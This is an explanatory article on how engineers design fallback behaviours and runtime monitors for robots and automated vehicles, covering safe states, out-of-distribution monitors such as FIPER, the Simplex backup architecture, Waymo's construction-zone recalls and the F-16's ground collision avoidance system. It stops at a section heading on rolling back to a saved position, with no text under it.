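# Fallback behaviours for robots in unanticipated situations, and the problem of defining least harm

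## What a fallback behaviour is, and why "least harm" has to be defined

A fallback behaviour is what engineers build a robot to do when it cannot, or should not, carry on with its task as planned. "Robot" here means any machine that senses its surroundings and moves through them on its own, such as an automated car or a cart that carries laundry around a hospital. The usual fallbacks are to stop, pull over, back away, hand control to a simpler program or ask a person. Many robots in car factories use the simplest fallback and shut down as soon as a human comes near. Salge (2017), in *Asimov’s Laws won’t stop robots harming humans*, points out that shutting down would not work for a self-driving car that has to move to avoid a collision, or for a care robot that might need to catch an old person who falls.

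Engineers have to choose a fallback without knowing what event will trigger it. They pick the action they expect to do least harm across the cases they can think of, and the robot then uses it in situations they did not anticipate. The choice is partly moral because it depends on a judgement about which outcomes are worse, and that judgement is hard to express in a form a machine can compute.

### Why nobody can list every situation

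Suppose someone asks a household robot to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. The robot has handled lamps and glassware before, but even if its arm touches only the lamp, it can drag the pitcher to the floor. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses this hypothetical case to show that a robot can recognise the objects in front of it, avoid collisions and still do damage. The new element is the relation between two familiar objects. A hundred household objects form 4,950 pairs, and two objects can tangle in more than one way.

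Earlier events further multiply the number of cases. In another of their scenarios, the robot wipes up spilled paint with a dark cloth and is interrupted before it finishes rinsing the cloth. Later, someone asks it to wipe a light-coloured chair. The folded cloth looks the same whether or not there is still paint inside it. The two situations call for different actions but produce the same camera image, so no catalogue of images can distinguish them.

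Faults inside the machine are also hard to anticipate. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) explain that an engineer must consider every combination of possible faults before claiming that a whole vehicle responds to faults in a given way. A set of n faults has 2ⁿ subsets, so twenty faults give 1,048,576. Automotive engineers regularly assume that only one fault occurs at a time, which makes the list manageable. But a single combination that the engineer has not covered is enough to invalidate the claim about the whole vehicle, and Stolte and colleagues call knowing them all "challenging to say the least".

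A robot that picks its own route also encounters more varied situations than one that follows a fixed route. *Robots & Robotics in Hospitals* (Timmins, 2023) contrasts older hospital carts, which follow magnetic tape or beacons and need a predictable route, with mobile robots that navigate freely by laser. Situations vary even more outdoors. In 1st Responder News' *Automated Delivery Robot disrupts Jersey City Fireground Activity*, Battalion Chief Richard Gorman reports that a delivery robot drove into an active fire scene. Firefighters had hung caution tape at chest height, well above the robot's sensors. The operator's logistics manager said the robot would have recognised a traffic cone. The robot made repeated K-turns in search of a way out. Looking for a clear path is presumably a sensible default on an ordinary pavement, but here it forced the crew to stop while they were taking down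 a 35-foot ladder.

### Design domains and safe states

Designers cannot cover every situation, so they state the conditions (places, weather, speeds, tasks) in which a system is designed to work. These conditions are called its operational design domain, a term from SAE J3016, an industry document that defines the vocabulary of driving automation. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, lists geography, time of day and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic among the conditions.

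The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* requires a developer to show that the vehicle drives safely inside its domain and detects when the domain's conditions no longer hold. The fallback must then bring the vehicle to a safe state, either by giving control back to a human driver or by reaching a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped condition for a vehicle that should not continue its trip. Defining a domain only limits the problem, though, because a lamp, a cord and a pitcher all lie well inside any domain that a maker would write for a household robot.

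Stolte and colleagues define a safe state as one in which a system "does not pose an unreasonable risk". This definition draws on ISO 26262, the safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in cars, which defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A machine in a safe state can therefore still hurt someone, because its risk is only below a threshold that somebody chose. Whether a state is safe also depends on the machine's surroundings. Stolte and colleagues observe that when a car pulls over after a fault, other road users may have to adapt to it.

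### Machines that may shut down and machines that may not

A fail-safe machine responds to a fault by giving up its function and going into a safe state, often by switching off. A fail-operational machine has to keep working despite the fault. According to *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021), engineers need a fail-operational design when deactivating the system does not immediately lead to a safe state. An aircraft in flight needs this design because switching off its controls would be dangerous. *System Reliability Engineering in the Age of Industry 4.0* (2024) describes how aircraft designers use redundancy, placing critical sensors or control units in different parts of the airframe so that a fire or an impact in one area does not disable them all.

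Engineers have used these words loosely, and Stolte and colleagues tried to pin them down with a small function. For a combination of faults f, they set

- o(f) = 1 if the system is in a safe state and still provides its function,
- o(f) = 0 if it is in a safe state but no longer provides its function,
- o(f) = −1 otherwise.

A system with o(f) = 0 is fail-safe for that combination, and one with o(f) = −1 is fail-unsafe. If o(f) = 1, the engineer compares the system's remaining performance with that of a fault-free system. The system is fail-operational if it has lost no performance and fail-degraded if it works less well, like a car whose engine drops into "limp home" mode and finishes the trip slowly.

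In their example of electronic steering, the classification of a failure depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Two motors, A and B, turn the steering rack. If motor A develops a fault and goes slack, it has failed safe. The steering as a whole is fail-operational only if B can supply all the torque the car requires. If B supplies less, but enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded.

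A humanoid robot does not fit this scheme well, because its emergency stop is itself a movement towards a stable stopping pose. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) addresses how to identify the states from which the robot can complete that movement without falling or hitting something.

All of these categories concern faults, and Stolte and colleagues assume that the engineers have specified the system sufficiently and fully considered its technical limits. An unanticipated situation, one that neither the robot's rules nor its training data cover, need not involve a fault. According to Gorman, nothing was wrong with the robot at the fire scene. The idea of a safe state still applies in such situations, as Stolte and colleagues intended, but the division into fail-safe and fail-operational applies less neatly because nobody has a list of situations in which to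 evaluate the function.

### What every default has to settle

A fallback behaviour has to specify what the robot does when its programs cannot identify the situation, and it needs a measure for deciding which outcomes are less harmful. Designers can leave that measure unstated, but any fallback they choose will imply one.

Some designers specify the order in which a robot should try its fallbacks. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), a robot that finds no acceptable action first brakes, using a manoeuvre the designers have checked in advance for every state in its operating envelope. If that fails, it reverses to the last position from which it had an acceptable action. It then searches again among more candidate plans, and finally asks a person to drive it. Braking first makes sense if stopping is harmless, but the advance check supports that assumption only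 within the envelope. The designers also want developers to report how often a robot falls back, alongside how often it collides, because they consider a robot useless if it stays safe only by repeatedly stopping.

The choice of fallback can matter a good deal even when the rule for raising the alarm stays the same. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) compares four fallbacks under the same alarm rule. Holding still lowered the task completion rate by 28 to 30 percentage points compared with retreating, with no measurable gain in safety. Two gentler fallbacks, which altered the planned motion as little as possible, raised the hazard rate by 9 to 33 points compared with retreating. These results come from one battery task, so they don't establish that retreating is better in general, but they do show that holding still is not automatically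 the cautious choice.

Published definitions of harm differ. In ISO 26262, harm means "physical injury or damage to the health of persons" and excludes damage to property. By that definition, a pitcher smashing on an empty floor is not a harm. Tsai and colleagues count injury to people and animals, and damage to property and to the robot itself, so they would count the smashed pitcher as a safety failure. Hutler, Rieder and colleagues, writing about healthcare robots in *Designing robots that do no harm* (2023), would add emotional, financial and reputational harms. They also note that a surgical robot must treat the planned incision as harmless and a nicked artery as a serious harm, although both are cuts.

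Regulators face the same choice. New United Nations rules for automated driving require manufacturers to demonstrate that their systems pose no unreasonable risk (UN News, 2026). At a meeting on the draft in May 2026, an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures raised the question of whose risk counts by proposing that "other road users" include animals. According to the session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the matter to its July session.

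Salge and his colleagues propose changing the measure so that a robot protects people's "empowerment", meaning their ability to affect their situation. Opening a locked door for someone raises their empowerment, restraining them lowers it for a while, and a serious injury may remove it altogether. A robot with this aim would normally avoid pushing people but could push someone out of the path of a falling object. Salge concedes that the idea needs much more work before it can run efficiently on any robot. Other researchers have tried to define harm formally, so that a program can calculate it.

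### Asimov's First Law and the trouble with standing still

The best-known attempt to define a robot's duty to avoid harm comes from fiction. Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, introduced in a 1942 short story, says that a robot "may not injure a human being" or, "through inaction, allow a human being ...". A robot that never moved would nearly always satisfy the first clause, but it would break the second whenever moving would have spared somebody an injury. If every available option leaves someone to come to harm, the law forbids them all and does not rank them.

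Hutler and colleagues object that the law blurs the duty not to cause harm with the duty to give aid, which medical ethics keeps separate. In their example, the duty to give aid is a reason for a surgeon to attempt a risky operation to save a patient's limb, while the duty not to cause harm is a reason not to operate. If the duty not to cause harm takes priority, there is some reason for a robot to stand still, because it would only be allowing any harm that follows, not causing it.

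Hutler and colleagues argue that once a robot has taken on a task, leaving it unfinished can itself cause harm. For example, a surgical robot that fails to remove a sponge from a wound is responsible for the resulting infection. Similarly, Tsai and colleagues point out that a household robot that abandons an errand while holding a full container still has to put the container down safely. The extent of these duties depends on the job and on what the robot can do. Hutler and colleagues suggest that an eldercare robot that cannot climb stairs is not responsible for preventing an accident on the floor above, but may be responsible for calling an ambulance.

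### A robot in a doorway

This example and its numbers are invented. During a fire alarm, a hospital delivery robot is standing in a doorway. Person X is beyond the door and needs the doorway clear. Person Y is lying on the floor behind the robot. The robot can stay where it is or reverse. A higher severity score means a worse injury.

| The robot's action | Risk to X | Risk to Y |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10% chance of an injury of severity 10 | None from the robot |
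| Reverse | None | 2% chance of an injury of severity 20 |

Real hospitals have to plan for part of this scene. California's building code had no provisions for robots that share exits with people, so OSHPD, the state office that reviews hospital buildings, issued a guideline called *Automated Guided Vehicle Systems (AGVS)* (2020). Under the guideline, a cart should confirm its path is clear before entering a doorway. It must not block more than half of the opening's required width or keep the doors from closing, and the hospital should demonstrate how its carts will go to a holding room during a fire alarm. A robot that stopped and filled the doorway would breach the guideline. But the guideline doesn't cover a person lying on the floor behind a cart, which can weigh more than 1,000 pounds when loaded.

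If the robot calls a nurse for instructions, it keeps blocking the door until the nurse answers. Staying makes an injury more likely, but reversing could cause the worse injury, to someone the robot could have left alone. However, X is in danger partly because the robot drove into the doorway. Neither the First Law nor the definition of a safe state specifies how much weight a designer should give each of these facts.

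## Recognising that a situation was not planned for

The hospital robot in the doorway can use a fallback only if its software detects that the delivery is no longer routine. This is the job of a runtime monitor, a program that watches the robot while it works and raises an alarm when something looks wrong or unfamiliar. Many monitors look for inputs that are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data used to train the system. A monitor can interrupt ordinary work with a false alarm, or fail to raise an alarm when the robot drives into a situation that nobody planned for.

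### Unfamiliar to the designers or unfamiliar to the software

A situation can lie inside a machine's operational design domain and still be new to its software. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector in a car built for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the car's domain, but the detector may also not have learned a rare European sign, which is inside the domain, because the sign appears in only a few training images. Engineers who choose training settings for the best overall score can also leave the detector unable to recognise one particular sign.

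A program that checks only the conditions of the domain, such as location and weather, could catch the Chinese sign, because the car would have to be in the wrong country to encounter it. It would miss the rare European sign, which a monitor can catch only by examining the learned software's inputs or outputs.

Inputs can also drift away from the training data while the task stays the same. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the relationship between inputs and their correct labels, p(y|x), does not. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision system trained on daytime images and used at night. The correct label for a pedestrian is the same, but the pixels are different. The cause may be in the surroundings, such as thicker fog than the designers expected, or in the machine, such as a camera that has begun to blur.

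### From camera image to alarm

FIPER (Failure Prediction at Runtime) is a monitor for robots that learn tasks by imitating human demonstrations. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, designed it to work without examples of failure. They argue that staging failures would endanger the robot and its surroundings, and that a robot can fail in too many ways to collect examples of them all.

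A program called a policy controls such a robot. The policy takes in camera images and readings of the robot's position, generates a short sequence of movements, carries out the first few, then plans again. FIPER computes two scores each time the policy plans.

One score measures how unfamiliar the scene is. FIPER doesn't work on the raw image, but on the list of numbers to which the policy has already reduced the image, because a change that matters to the policy is more likely to show up there. It feeds these numbers into two neural networks. The target network, g, has random weights that never change, so its outputs are arbitrary but fixed. The engineers train the predictor network, f, to reproduce those outputs, using only data from successful runs. The score for an observation O is the distance between the two outputs:

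s(O) = ‖f(O) − g(O)‖

The distance is small for scenes like those in the successful runs, because f was trained to match g on them, and it is usually larger for a new kind of scene. This technique is called random network distillation.

The other score measures the policy's uncertainty about what to do. FIPER has the policy generate a batch of alternative plans for the same scene, divides the possible hand positions into cells and counts how many plans fall in each cell at each step. If p is the share of plans in a cell, the entropy at that step is −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the cells. The score is the sum of the entropies for all the steps. If four of eight plans put the hand in one cell to the left of an obstacle and the other four put it in one cell to the right, the entropy at that step is 1 bit. If the eight plans fall in eight different cells, it is 3 bits. Römer and colleagues chose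 entropy over variance because variance would be large in the first case too, even though passing on either side is fine.

FIPER then adds up each score over a window of recent planning steps, because these policies often recover from brief anomalies. It raises an alarm only if both totals exceed their thresholds. Its output is a single yes or no, and another part of the robot's software has to choose the response.

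### Setting the threshold

A raw score has no natural scale, so engineers need a way to choose the threshold above which it should trigger an alarm. Römer and colleagues use conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets the threshold from a sample of ordinary runs. In the simplest version, they record the highest score in each successful run. With 50 runs and a tolerated false alarm rate of 10%, the threshold is the 46th lowest of those scores.

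If a new successful run comes from the same conditions as the other 50, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 51 positions when ranked with theirs. Only five of those positions are above the 46th peak, so the chance of a false alarm at any point during the run is at most 5/51, or 9.8%. For M runs and a tolerated false-alarm rate δ, the engineers take the peak at position ⌈(M + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. The method needs no assumption about the shape of the scores' distribution, but it does need enough runs. Römer and colleagues had only ten for each of their physical tasks, and by this formula ten runs cannot support a bound below 1 in 11, because a stricter bound would require the eleventh-lowest of ten numbers.

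The guarantee limits false alarms on successful runs but not missed failures. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that a limit on missed failures would require data about failures. The guarantee also holds only while new runs resemble the old ones, so it does not cover the unfamiliar situations the monitor is meant to detect. If a hospital moves the robot to a ward with different lighting, a successful run there may score higher than any run in the sample, and the argument from ranks no longer applies.

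### What FIPER caught and what it flagged by mistake

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object into place) and two physical ones (folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair). They made scenes unfamiliar by changing, for example, the size of the blocks or the starting position of the chair. They then compared the alarms with how each run ended, so the results cover only the alarm, not any fallback that might follow it.

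FIPER's balanced accuracy, the mean of the share of failures it flagged and the share of successes it did not flag, averaged 78% over the five tasks. The best of four earlier methods averaged 69%. FIPER scored 96% on the chair task but 66% on sorting, where one earlier method scored 67%. Each physical task had only 20 test runs.

The average also hides a choice about the threshold:

| Rule for raising the alarm | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged | Average time of a correct alarm, as a share of the maximum run length |
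|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores high, threshold set separately for each moment | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both scores high, conformal threshold that varies over the run | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both scores high, constant conformal threshold | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Either score high, threshold set separately for each moment | 100% | 95% | 2% |

The 78% comes from the first row, which uses a threshold that the conformal guarantee does not cover. With the thresholds it does cover, FIPER missed 28% or 41% of failures and still flagged 13% to 16% of successful runs, although Römer and colleagues had set the tolerated rate between 1% and 10%. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because most of the test runs used altered scenes, to which it doesn't apply. The researchers had also used the same runs to train the predictor network and to set the thresholds, which is not valid under the proof.

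### Strange scenes that are harmless and ordinary ones that are not

In the sorting task, the robot succeeded in 89% of familiar runs and 57% of altered ones. A monitor that raised an alarm at every altered scene would therefore have interrupted more runs that were going to succeed than fail. In the stacking task, the robot failed in 40% of familiar runs, and a monitor that checked only for unfamiliar scenes could have missed all of these failures. This is why FIPER combines unfamiliarity with indecision. One earlier method, which measured only how far a scene was from the training examples, flagged about three-quarters of successful runs.

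"Failure" in these tests means not finishing the task, which is different from causing harm. A run of the stacking task counts as a success once a block is in the target area, even if the robot's arm knocked over other objects on the way. In the household case from Tsai and colleagues, a monitor calibrated on successful lamp deliveries might score the run as normal even if the cord pulled the pitcher off the table.

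The doorway example has the same problem. Suppose the hospital robot has only a forward-facing camera. Harmless paper decorations hung across the door might produce a high unfamiliarity score. Person Y, lying on the floor behind the robot, would not affect the score, even though the robot was about to reverse into them.

Choosing the threshold also involves a judgement about harm. Römer and colleagues suggest that where a failure could directly endanger people, designers might raise the alarm when either score is high. Combined with the constant conformal threshold, that rule caught 93% of failures but also flagged 57% of successful runs. Whether that many false alarms are acceptable depends on the fallback, since stopping the robot in a fire exit may itself hurt someone.

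### Why most alarms can be false

Unplanned situations are usually rare, and rarity makes even a good monitor's alarms unreliable. Suppose that 1 decision in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and that a monitor catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million decisions:

- 100 are unfamiliar, and the monitor flags 95 of them;
- 999,900 are familiar, and the monitor flags 9,999 of them.

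Of the 10,094 alarms, 95 (0.94%) are real. A robot that made one decision a second would raise about 36 false alarms an hour. If each of them called a nurse, staff would probably switch the robot off before the first real alarm.

If unfamiliar situations made up 1 decision in 100, about 49% of the same monitor's alarms would be real. Failures tend to be common in laboratory tests too, because researchers need plenty of them to measure a monitor's performance. In the pretzel task, half of the test runs failed. If FIPER kept its 91% detection rate and 35% false-alarm rate in a workplace where 1 run in 100 failed, 10,000 runs would produce 91 correct alarms and 3,465 false ones, so under 3% of its alarms would be correct.

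To make half of the alarms real in the original example, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1 in 100 to roughly 1 in 10,500 while still catching as many unfamiliar decisions. Waiting for several suspicious moments in a row helps. Römer and colleagues found that judging each moment alone flagged most successful runs, and that adding up scores over a window flagged far fewer. But consecutive camera images are nearly identical, so whatever caused one false alarm will often cause the next. Two false alarms in a row are therefore more common than the 1 in 10,000 expected from independent errors at 1% each.

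### Robotaxis in closed lanes

Missed situations are harder to count than false alarms, because people often discover them only when something goes wrong in public. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had a series of such cases in April and May 2026. According to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, and seven in the San Francisco area entered freeway lanes with active roadworks. One passenger described signs, lights and police in the distance, and said the car sped up.

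Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. From 16 June it updated their software to detect and avoid entering construction zones, according to the recall summary *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). Closed-lane incidents resumed in the autumn. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, describing a later Waymo filing, counts eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November.

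On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". It based this response on two of the November events. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing the traffic behind them. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* attributes both dates to a department spokesperson. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department stressed that the new incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action for similar ones in May.

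Waymo replied that the construction-zone encounters had caused no collisions or injuries. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) adds that the company's crash rate per million miles is falling, according to the newspaper's own analysis of federal data. A vehicle can have a low crash rate on ordinary roads and still have a serious weakness in rare situations, because those situations account for few of the miles in the average.

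The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where police direct traffic by hand. Waymo had no software fix yet for the closed lanes, so it took its cars off freeways nationwide. In effect, it shrank the operational design domain to exclude a situation the cars could not reliably handle.

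The hand-signal recall followed a collision on 8 May. According to AutoSpies' account of the filing, an officer signalled the car to stop and it did. Crossing traffic then hid the officer, the junction appeared clear, and the car moved forward into the path of another vehicle. A crash report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, probably about the same collision, places it in Austin, Texas, at 8 mph, with no reported injuries. The car responded correctly to the unusual instruction but did not keep obeying it. As with the cloth that had paint folded inside, the current image looked harmless and the danger was apparent only from earlier events, so a monitor that scored each image separately would have been unlikely to raise an alarm.

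The freeway cases may also involve more than a failure to notice. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the federal road-safety regulator about the June recall, Waymo gives two possible causes joined by "and/or": the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. An unfamiliarity alarm might help with the first but would do little about the second, because the software may have identified the cones correctly and ranked them too low. A separate Waymo recall concerned flooded roads. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on faster roads the car could detect a lane that might be too deep to cross, but slow down instead of stopping. Software can also detect an event but misjudge it, as a Cruise robotaxi's software did with its own collision in 2023.

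Roadworks on a freeway are foreseeable, and by the autumn Waymo had written software specifically for them. The police manoeuvre on Interstate 280 is closer to a situation outside a driver's experience. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls first encountering one after he moved to California. He didn't know what it was, but when he saw patrol cars swerving across the lanes with their lights on, he slowed down and stayed behind them.

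## Handing control to a backup

A robot can switch to a backup without recognising what is unusual about its situation. FIPER and similar monitors compare the current scene with training data. An older kind of trigger checks only whether a simpler program, the backup controller, could still keep the robot safe after its next action. Engineers have tested or proved the backup controller more thoroughly than the main program. They call this arrangement run-time assurance.

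### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates the design to around 1997. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

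Sorting a list of numbers shows the principle. A fast program that nobody has proved correct sorts the list, and a short check tests whether the output has the same numbers in the right order. If it doesn't, the system sorts the list again with a slow method that engineers have proved correct, so the final list is right even if the fast program makes a mistake.

A robot can't check its work afterwards in this way, because it can't undo a collision. It has to check each action before carrying it out. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) divides the job among three programs:

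- The high-performance controller does the ordinary work. It may be a neural network, and nobody has to prove anything about it.
- The high-assurance controller is the backup. Engineers design it to keep the machine stable and safe, even if it does the task slowly or not at all.
- The decision module switches to the backup when the main controller's next action might be unsafe, and switches back once the machine is safe and stable.

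This approach is attractive for learned software because engineers no longer need to verify the part they understand least. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends a layer of this kind for learned controllers, so that they have authority only while the conditions the safety argument depends on hold.

### When the switch has to happen

Let x be the machine's state, such as its position and speed, and let f(x, u) be the state that follows if it takes action u. S is the set of safe states, those without a collision. R is a smaller set inside S. It contains the states from which the backup, acting alone, can keep the machine in S from then on. The decision module allows an action only if

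f(x, u) ∈ R.

A machine that starts in R and follows this rule never leaves S. Every allowed action leads to another state in R, and when the module blocks an action, the backup takes over from a state it can handle. The argument holds no matter what proposed the action.

Suppose the hospital robot travels at v = 1.5 m/s, and its backup is a brake that slows it by a = 1.5 m/s² (these figures are also invented). It needs v/a seconds to stop and averages half its original speed in that time, so its stopping distance is

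d = v²/2a = 0.75 m.

R is then the set of states in which the clear distance ahead is at least v²/2a. If the module decides ten times a second, the robot travels 0.15 m between decisions. With 1.00 m clear, continuing would leave 0.85 m, so the module allows it. Continuing again would leave 0.70 m, so the module brakes the robot, which stops 0.10 m from the obstacle.

A module that checked only whether the next action would cause a collision would let the robot carry on until it was 0.10 m from the obstacle. The robot would then brake too late and hit the obstacle at about 1.4 m/s.

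*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* compares both kinds of check on simulated manipulation tasks, with 600 runs for each version. The full check requires every action to leave the robot still able to carry out its certified braking manoeuvre.

| Check on the robot's actions | Tasks completed | Runs with a collision | Runs in which the robot got stuck | Fallback rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
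| None | 54% | 18% | 12% | 0% |
| Geometric check of the next step only | 53% | 11% | 14% | 6% |
| Full check | 55% | 4% | 17% | 11% |
| Full check, with a learned model ranking the allowed actions | 62% | 3% | 9% | 8% |

The full check also covers joint limits, steep slopes and forbidden areas, so the fall from 11% to 4% isn't due to stopping distance alone. In the last row, the learned model can choose only among actions that pass the check. The designers kept the check separate from the model because any finite penalty for risk could be outweighed if the model's estimate of the risk were wrong enough.

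### What the proof takes for granted

Even though its logic is valid, the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model f and the set R that engineers calculate from it. If someone has just mopped the corridor and the hospital robot's brakes work half as well, the robot needs 1.5 m to stop. R doesn't account for the wet floor, so the decision module still waits until 0.85 m is left, and the robot hits the obstacle at about 1 m/s.

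*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* lists other conditions that would void its guarantee: a transparent obstacle that the depth sensor misses, a load that changes the stopping distance, or a person who steps into the robot's path after the check. More generally, Hodge and colleagues note that nobody can assume a safety guarantee holds once a system has left its operational design domain. An unanticipated situation is, almost by definition, one in which nobody has checked the model. A backup therefore protects well against a main controller that behaves strangely in familiar conditions, but less well when the conditions themselves are unfamiliar.

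The backup also has to run. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee requires the safety controller and the decision module to run correctly in every control cycle. A fault that crashes the operating system can stop both at once.

Designers can allow for bad conditions by assuming weak brakes at all times. With 0.75 m clear, the hospital robot could then travel at only about 1.1 m/s. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) try to reduce such restrictions by giving a mobile robot several certified backups and calculating the safe region for the current context as it drives. If one backup brakes and another swerves, the main controller can stay in charge as long as either would work. They report that their system stayed safe when they injected faults, and that it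 shielded a controller trained by imitation. But wider margins and extra backups help only with variations that somebody has anticipated.

Proving in advance that a backup is safe is hard, and engineers disagree about whether it is necessary. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that relies on proving the backup and the switch safe, and another that has the machine test the backup's plans as it runs. In the second approach, the machine always keeps the latest plan that passed the test and can revert to it at any time. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove that checks of this kind can replace advance verification. In one of their case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

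Neither approach specifies what belongs in S. The hospital robot in the doorway is already standing still, so a decision module that checks only for the robot's own collisions would place it in R indefinitely. The calculation omits Person X's 10% chance of injury because nobody defined a blocked exit as unsafe.

### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

Fighter aircraft have carried a system of this kind for more than a decade. According to *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), flying into the ground is the leading cause of F-16 fatalities, and hard manoeuvres can leave a pilot disoriented or unconscious. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which contains no machine learning, monitors the aircraft's state relative to the ground and takes over if the aircraft is about to crash. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*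 (2023) treats it as run-time assurance in which the pilot takes the place of the complex, unverified controller.

The collision avoidance system's designers ranked three requirements: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last because an automatic manoeuvre at the wrong moment could cause an accident that would not otherwise have happened. And if the system regularly took control without good reason, pilots would want to turn it off.

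The second requirement is that the system wait until after a human pilot would have pulled up, so that if it intervenes, the pilot has almost certainly missed the danger. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) expresses this mathematically by requiring at least one control to reach its maximum setting before the aircraft's closest approach to the ground. If a gentler recovery would have been enough, the system acted too early.

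The same paper reports that the system saved eight pilots and seven aircraft between November 2014, when it entered service on the F-16, and 2019. It also quotes a projection that the system would save nine pilots and 11 aircraft over the F-16's remaining service life, so it had nearly reached the projected number of pilots within about five years. The tally counts rescues but not needless activations, which makes it good evidence on the third requirement but weak evidence on the two that rank above it.

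Auto GCAS works under conditions that few ground robots share. The terrain doesn't move, one outcome is plainly worse than all the others, and climbing is nearly always safe. A robot in a corridor may have people on every side, and no single manoeuvre is safe in every situation it might meet.

### Trying several fallbacks in order

One option is to give the robot a list of fallbacks, like the four-step sequence in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, which starts with braking and ends with a call to a person. The stopping-distance check keeps braking available as long as the robot's model is accurate, so the other three steps mainly get a stopped robot moving again. In simulated tests, the system recovered in 63% of cases with the full check but no learned ranking, and in 70% with the ranking. The designers haven't tried the system on a physical robot.

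*InFeR* (Wang, Loo and Hsu, 2025) chooses a fallback based on what triggered the alarm. The software gives each camera image an unfamiliarity score, then produces a heat map of the parts of the image that raised it. It divides the map into left, centre and right. If the unfamiliar region is on the right, the robot turns left, and if it is on the left, the robot turns right. Otherwise the robot backtracks by replaying its recent movements in reverse. After a set number of failed attempts, it halts and calls for help.

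They tested this on Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, with 20 trials for each type of failure. For comparison, they also tested a "blind" version that picked recovery movements at random.

| Situation | Handled correctly, using the heat map | Handled correctly, choosing at random |
|---|---|---|
| An obstacle appears suddenly at close range | 85% | 55% |
| The robot is stuck, but a few movements would free it | 75% | 55% |
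| Dead end, where the right response is to call for help | 95% | 75% |

Both versions detected these situations equally often, so the gap comes from the choice of fallback. With only 20 trials per row, no single difference is statistically significant at the 5% level, although all of them favour the heat map. Some failures occurred because stray bright spots on the map steered the robot back to where it was stuck. In a longer demonstration, the robot completed a 300-metre route through a cluttered plaza and a park without human help, recovering from three failures on the way.

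Backtracking relies on the space behind the robot still being clear. Wang and colleagues describe it as a return through "known safe states", but those states may have become unsafe since the robot passed through them, and the cameras in their tests covered only 140 degrees. In the doorway example, the hospital robot replaying its last few movements in reverse would move towards person Y without weighing Y's 2% chance of a severe injury against the danger to X.

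### Rolling back to a saved position

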